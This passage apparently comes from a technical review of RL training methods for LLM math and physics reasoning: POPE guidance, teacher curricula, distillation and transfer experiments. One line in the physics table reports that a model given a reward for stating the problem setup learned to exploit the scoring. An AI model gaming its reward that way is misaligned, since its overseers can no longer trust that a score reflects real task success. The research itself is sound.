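Problems that need outside help are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used training set, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

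They then collected 256 hard problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. On fresh samples, the untrained model still solved these problems 0.57% of the time. A problem with that success rate would go unsolved in 128 attempts nearly half the time. In training with eight rollouts per problem, fewer than one group of rollouts in twenty would contain a correct answer.

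### Why more exploration did not help

Training with GRPO on only the hard problems raised pass@16 on them from 7.4% to 32.9%. Qu and colleagues tried several standard ways to speed this up, but none worked.

Training with both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty produced about the same share of solvable problems as ordinary GRPO. Token entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high. Because rewards were so rare, the bonus was probably the most consistent influence on the weight updates, and choosing tokens more randomly does not produce better approaches to a problem.

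Loosening the clipping rule also raised entropy without making more problems solvable, and the results depended heavily on the exact clipping limit. Qu and colleagues explain that a single update takes probability away from the tokens the model had favored but is too small to make the model reproduce the new solution. The model becomes less certain, so its next rollouts are more random, and the effect compounds. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a looser upper limit helped by preventing entropy collapse, but their model already solved many of its training problems.

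Training for pass@k lowered both pass@1 and pass@8 on the hard problems, and larger values of k lowered them further. Changing the weight on successes has no effect on a group that has none. When a group did contain a success, this version of the objective also gave credit to wrong rollouts, which narrowed the gap in credit between right and wrong rollouts. The estimators described earlier that give wrong rollouts no credit would avoid this problem, but they still wouldn't help with groups that have no successes.

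### Interference between easy and hard problems

Qu and colleagues mixed the 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones that the model solved about 30% of the time. Pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first, but leveled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. Adding problems that the model solved about 60% of the time was even less useful.

They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards, which hinders learning elsewhere. A group gives a training signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers. At p = 0.3, 94% of groups of eight do, compared with about 4% at p = 0.0057. With equal numbers of these easy and hard problems, about 95% of the groups that give a signal come from the easy ones. Updates from the easy problems can also lower p on the hard ones, because both rely on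 the same weights.

A smaller experiment used one easy and one hard problem. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model usually got no reward until it solved the problem once by luck, and then it learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject considerably delayed learning. The paper inconsistently describes the effect of adding a related easy problem, as a slight help in one place and a delay in another.

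These results do not contradict the ten-step example or the artificial-language study, where the easier problems involved the same steps as the hard ones. Qu and colleagues chose their easier problems by success rate, so many may have had little in common with the hard ones.

### Starting from part of a solution

Their own method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a solution written by a person or another reliable source. It works as follows:

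1. For each hard problem, the trainer tries several evenly spaced cut-off points in the known solution and keeps the shortest opening from which the untrained model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, it uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. It adds this opening to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
3. It trains with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the hard problems. Easy problems are optional.

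The updates apply only to tokens that the model wrote itself, so the model never learns to imitate the known solution directly.

A problem is much easier when the prompt also includes the opening of a solution. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) found that the average reward rose from 0.091 with no opening to 0.790 with the longest one. The same paper raises the objection that training on guided prompts improves answers to those prompts, whereas the user will supply only the problem.

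The learning carries over anyway because finding the beginning of a solution is rarely rewarded until the model has learned to finish it. Suppose the model finds the first half of a solution in 2% of attempts and completes the second half in 2% of those. Then its success rate p is 0.04%, and about one group of eight in 300 contains a success. Supplying the first half as an opening raises the success rate to 2%, and 15% of groups now contain a success. If training raises the second half's success rate to 60%, the model solves the original problem in 1.2% of attempts, 30 times as often as before, even though it is no better at the first half. About 9% of groups without the opening then contain a success, so GRPO can start to reinforce the first half as well.

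This works only if the model can use what it learned when its own first half differs from the one in the prompt. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models can do this because they often restate, check and redo earlier steps. Guided rollouts therefore also pass through positions the model could reach unaided.

To test this, they changed the instruction to make the model continue without repeating or paraphrasing any of the given opening. The model then did better on the guided problems but had a lower pass@32 on the unguided ones. This result fits the explanation well, but the new instruction may also have changed the rollouts in other ways.

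### What the guidance added

The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 with up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The hard problems are the ones used in training. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 were new to the model. HMMT is a student competition that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% / 7.4% | 48.1% / 77.3% | 29.1% / 53.0% |
| Hard | 13.6% / 32.9% | 49.6% / 81.4% | 31.0% / 63.8% |
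| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% / 42.5% | 53.1% / 82.6% | 37.8% / 67.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% / 23.8% | 57.2% / 82.5% | 37.2% / 62.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with guidance | 14.3% / 38.9% | 58.8% / 83.9% | 38.1% / 67.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 61.9% / 83.8% | 37.0% / 60.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0% / 36.4% | 62.0% / 84.3% | 40.5% / 70.4% |

Guidance raised pass@16 on the hard problems by 10 to 15 percentage points in all three mixtures. It also removed most of the harm caused by including easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.2% without guidance and 14.0% with it.

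The benefit on new problems was smaller. On AIME, guidance never added more than 1.4 points to pass@16, and the easy problems accounted for most of the rise in pass@1. On HMMT, it added between 3.7 and 10.3 points to pass@16, but these contests have only about 30 problems each, so even the largest gain is about three problems. The results also stop at 16 attempts, so they are little evidence about coverage at hundreds of attempts.

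Training the model to imitate the same human solutions was much worse than using them as prompts. Pass@1 fell to 33.9% on AIME, well below the untrained model, and was only 2.0% on the hard problems. Human solutions skip steps and read very differently from a model's own reasoning. When Qu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the openings followed by its own successful completions, pass@1 on the hard problems reached 5.1%. Further reinforcement learning on that fine-tuned model solved hardly any more problems than ordinary GRPO.

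*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) could not compare its method exactly with POPE. The code for choosing POPE's openings was not public, so the comparison used openings of fixed length.

Other methods supply the help more sparingly. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compresses a reference solution into a hint and uses it only when a group of attempts gives no training signal. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from the reference solution and a failed attempt, and scores each hint partly on whether the learning is likely to transfer. At least one large developer, Baidu, also uses the idea. Its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial outlines of the reasoning to hard problems and revealing less of them as training goes on.

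### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues use outside solutions as examples to imitate, but only a few of them. Each round of their curriculum has three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, with three random seeds. The trainer sorts the problems by the average number of attempts before the first success. "Frontier" problems take 33 to 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems take more than 256.
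2. **Teach near the boundary.** A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, each with a check halfway through and a brief look at another method. The model learns to imitate them.
3. **Practice.** The model trains with GRPO on a range of difficulties that still produces enough successes to learn from.

The next round starts by locating the boundary again. Over three rounds, a model receives only 60 to 103 teacher solutions. The table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

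| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Average | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% |

The curriculum raised coverage by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5, but results varied widely between models. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR raised coverage by 14 points without a teacher, compared with 17 for the curriculum. The curriculum's advantage was largest on the Llama model, where ordinary RLVR had performed very poorly.

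Cai and colleagues also count individual problems. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the five starting models had failed in 256 attempts, but no longer solved 38 that the starting models had solved. These counts are approximate, because they do not always match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86.

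It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the teacher, because the paper doesn't compare its method with the teacher's solutions alone or the curriculum alone. It also doesn't name the teacher or give the token limit. The first round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides some evidence. The model imitated 25 solutions and then practiced only on its 113 Beyond problems. Afterwards 41 were left, so at least 57 were no longer Beyond even though the model had not seen a teacher's solution to them. But the number of training problems that it solved on the first attempt also rose, from 141 to 1,070 out of 1,948.

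Brief training on the hardest problems is unlikely to have taught the model the mathematics for more than 900 others. It could more easily have taught the model to finish its answers and put them in the required form, as all the teacher's solutions did. The starting scores also support this explanation. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length, got only 15.2% of MATH-500 right in one attempt. Yang tested five smaller models of this kind, and 85% to 91% of the MATH-500 answers they finished within 16,000 tokens were right. Some of the added coverage may therefore come from ability that the model already had but the test conditions had hidden.

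### Learning from a stronger model throughout

Full distillation, which trains a model on a large number of solutions from a stronger one, has the clearest record of extending coverage. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the original's at every k measured, including the largest. They conclude that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns it lacked.

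The teacher's extra knowledge is one likely reason, and the training objective may be another. Ordinary distillation minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, which penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes. Suppose the teacher uses method A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the student uses B only 0.1% of the time. The divergence is then 0.37, and it grows without limit as the student's use of B approaches zero. The divergence from student to teacher is 0.10 and stays below 0.11 even if the student drops B altogether, so a student trained to minimize it can abandon B with little penalty. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers this difference as a speculative explanation for why distillation raises pass@k at large k more reliably than reinforcement learning. However, a student trained to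 cover all the teacher's methods may also put probability on wrong answers that lie between them, which lowers pass@1.

Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token, usually with the student-to-teacher version of the divergence. This can narrow the student's output. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found high entropy at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. Effects on coverage vary by task. In *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned programming from a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning:

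| Benchmark | pass@1, before → after | pass@16, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 64.6% → 69.5% | 73.5% → 72.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5% → 26.8% | 50.4% → 54.2% |

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that coverage sometimes falls but not always.

Whether a teacher has gone through RLVR matters more than its size. In *OPDArena* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B gained 4.0 points in mathematics from a 4B teacher trained with RLVR and 6.6 from an 8B one. Teachers of the same sizes without RLVR changed its score by −0.8 and +0.5 points. A model that acts as its own teacher may lose variety. In the earlier toy problem with two rewarded blocks of actions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues had the model learn from a copy of itself that could see one of the model's own correct answers. Unlike with GRPO, the model settled on whichever block it had slightly favored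 at the start, however strong the KL penalty.

### A training run in which help did not transfer

Yang tested directly whether a model keeps the knowledge it receives in training. The test used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, trained on physics problems with a close relative of GRPO for up to 60 updates. Each update used 96 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, and answers could be up to 12,000 tokens long.

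The help was a problem's setup, which is the choice of physical principles and relevant quantities that comes before any algebra. On 116 problems, the share on which the model earned at least some credit in four attempts rose from 34.5% to 57.8% when the prompt included the setup. Including the setup of a different problem raised the share by less than two percentage points.

Yang then supplied the setup in five ways during training, and gave no help when testing on 87 hard problems from another source. The last column shows the difference in average score from plain reinforcement learning, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

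| How training supplied the setup | Effect during training | Held-out score against plain RL |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, less often as training went on | The model stated 92% of the setup's claims, up from 55% | +1 (−1 to +3) |
| Correct derivations from a model that saw the setup, placed in all-failed groups | Success on those problems rose from 12% to 59% | −5 (−8 to −3) |
| The model wrote its own setup, and a judge model scored it | The setups' score rose from 0.29 to 0.45 | −3 (−5 to −1) |
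| Fine-tuning on 210 derivations that opened with a stronger model's questions | 99% of answers opened with questions | No gain over the untrained model |
| A reward for stating the setup | The model learned to exploit the scoring | Not measurable |

The model learned what each of the first four methods taught, but none was shown to help on new problems more than plain reinforcement learning did. Plain reinforcement learning raised the held-out score from 16% to 26%, almost entirely because the model finished 69% of its answers, up from 39%, while its accuracy on finished answers stayed at 38%.

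Yang suggests that training favors finishing over knowledge about individual problems because finishing earns reward on every problem, so its effects add up across a batch, while knowledge about one problem gets a signal only from that problem. Consistent with this, repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not change it on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out set.

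Each treatment had only one run, and differences below about three points were too small to detect. Yang also wrote an easier counterpart to each of the 160 hard training problems, with the same physics in a new situation. Scores rose by 9.6 points more on counterparts of problems where plain training had earned rewards than on the other counterparts. Part of that difference came from finishing more answers, and the rest was not clearly above zero, so there may have been some transfer.

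### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to. In both POPE and Yang's run, help worked well on the problems where it was given. On new problems, guidance in POPE raised pass@1 by 0.1 to 3.5 points on AIME and by 0.9 to 6.8 points on HMMT. Three of those six gains are too small for Yang to have detected.

Several differences probably favored POPE:

- Its prompts contained steps that the model could simply continue, whereas a physics setup leaves the whole derivation to do.
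- It kept guided and unguided versions of each problem side by side throughout, so a skill learned on one could earn rewards on the other right away.
- Its test problems were competition mathematics, like its training problems. The held-out physics problems came from a different collection and mostly referred to figures that the model could not see.
- Its model had 16,000 tokens and mostly needed correct ideas. The physics model failed to finish most held-out answers, so learning to be brief was the quickest way to earn more.

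Scale may matter as well, since the physics model saw each problem only about twice. Among the released models Yang compared, the two trained with hints or partial solutions, QuestA and KnowRL, had the highest net reach on the harder physics set, though it was under two percentage points. These two models also shared training problems, which may explain their lead better than the hints do. The test did not include large-scale distillation, so the result is not evidence against it.

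### What still counts as verifiable rewards alone

Entropy bonuses, pass@k objectives, added easy problems and repeated practice require only problems and a way to check the answers. POPE's rewards come only from the answer check, and the model learns only from its own text, but half of its prompts for hard problems contain part of a solution from another source. The same is true of the methods that use hints. The curriculum by Cai and colleagues uses more outside help, because the model imitates a teacher before GRPO begins. Distillation needs no verifier, although the useful teachers in *OPDArena* had learned from verifiable rewards.

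Yue and colleagues' claim that training adds no new solutions was about runs without such help, so gains from POPE or a teacher do not refute it. A fair test of the claim has to leave out reference solutions.

POPE needs a written solution to every problem it guides, and so does a teacher demonstrating how to solve one. If nobody has solved a problem, there is no opening of a solution to put in the prompt, and any help has to come from related problems with known solutions. Transfer to new problems therefore matters most, although the evidence for it is the weakest.
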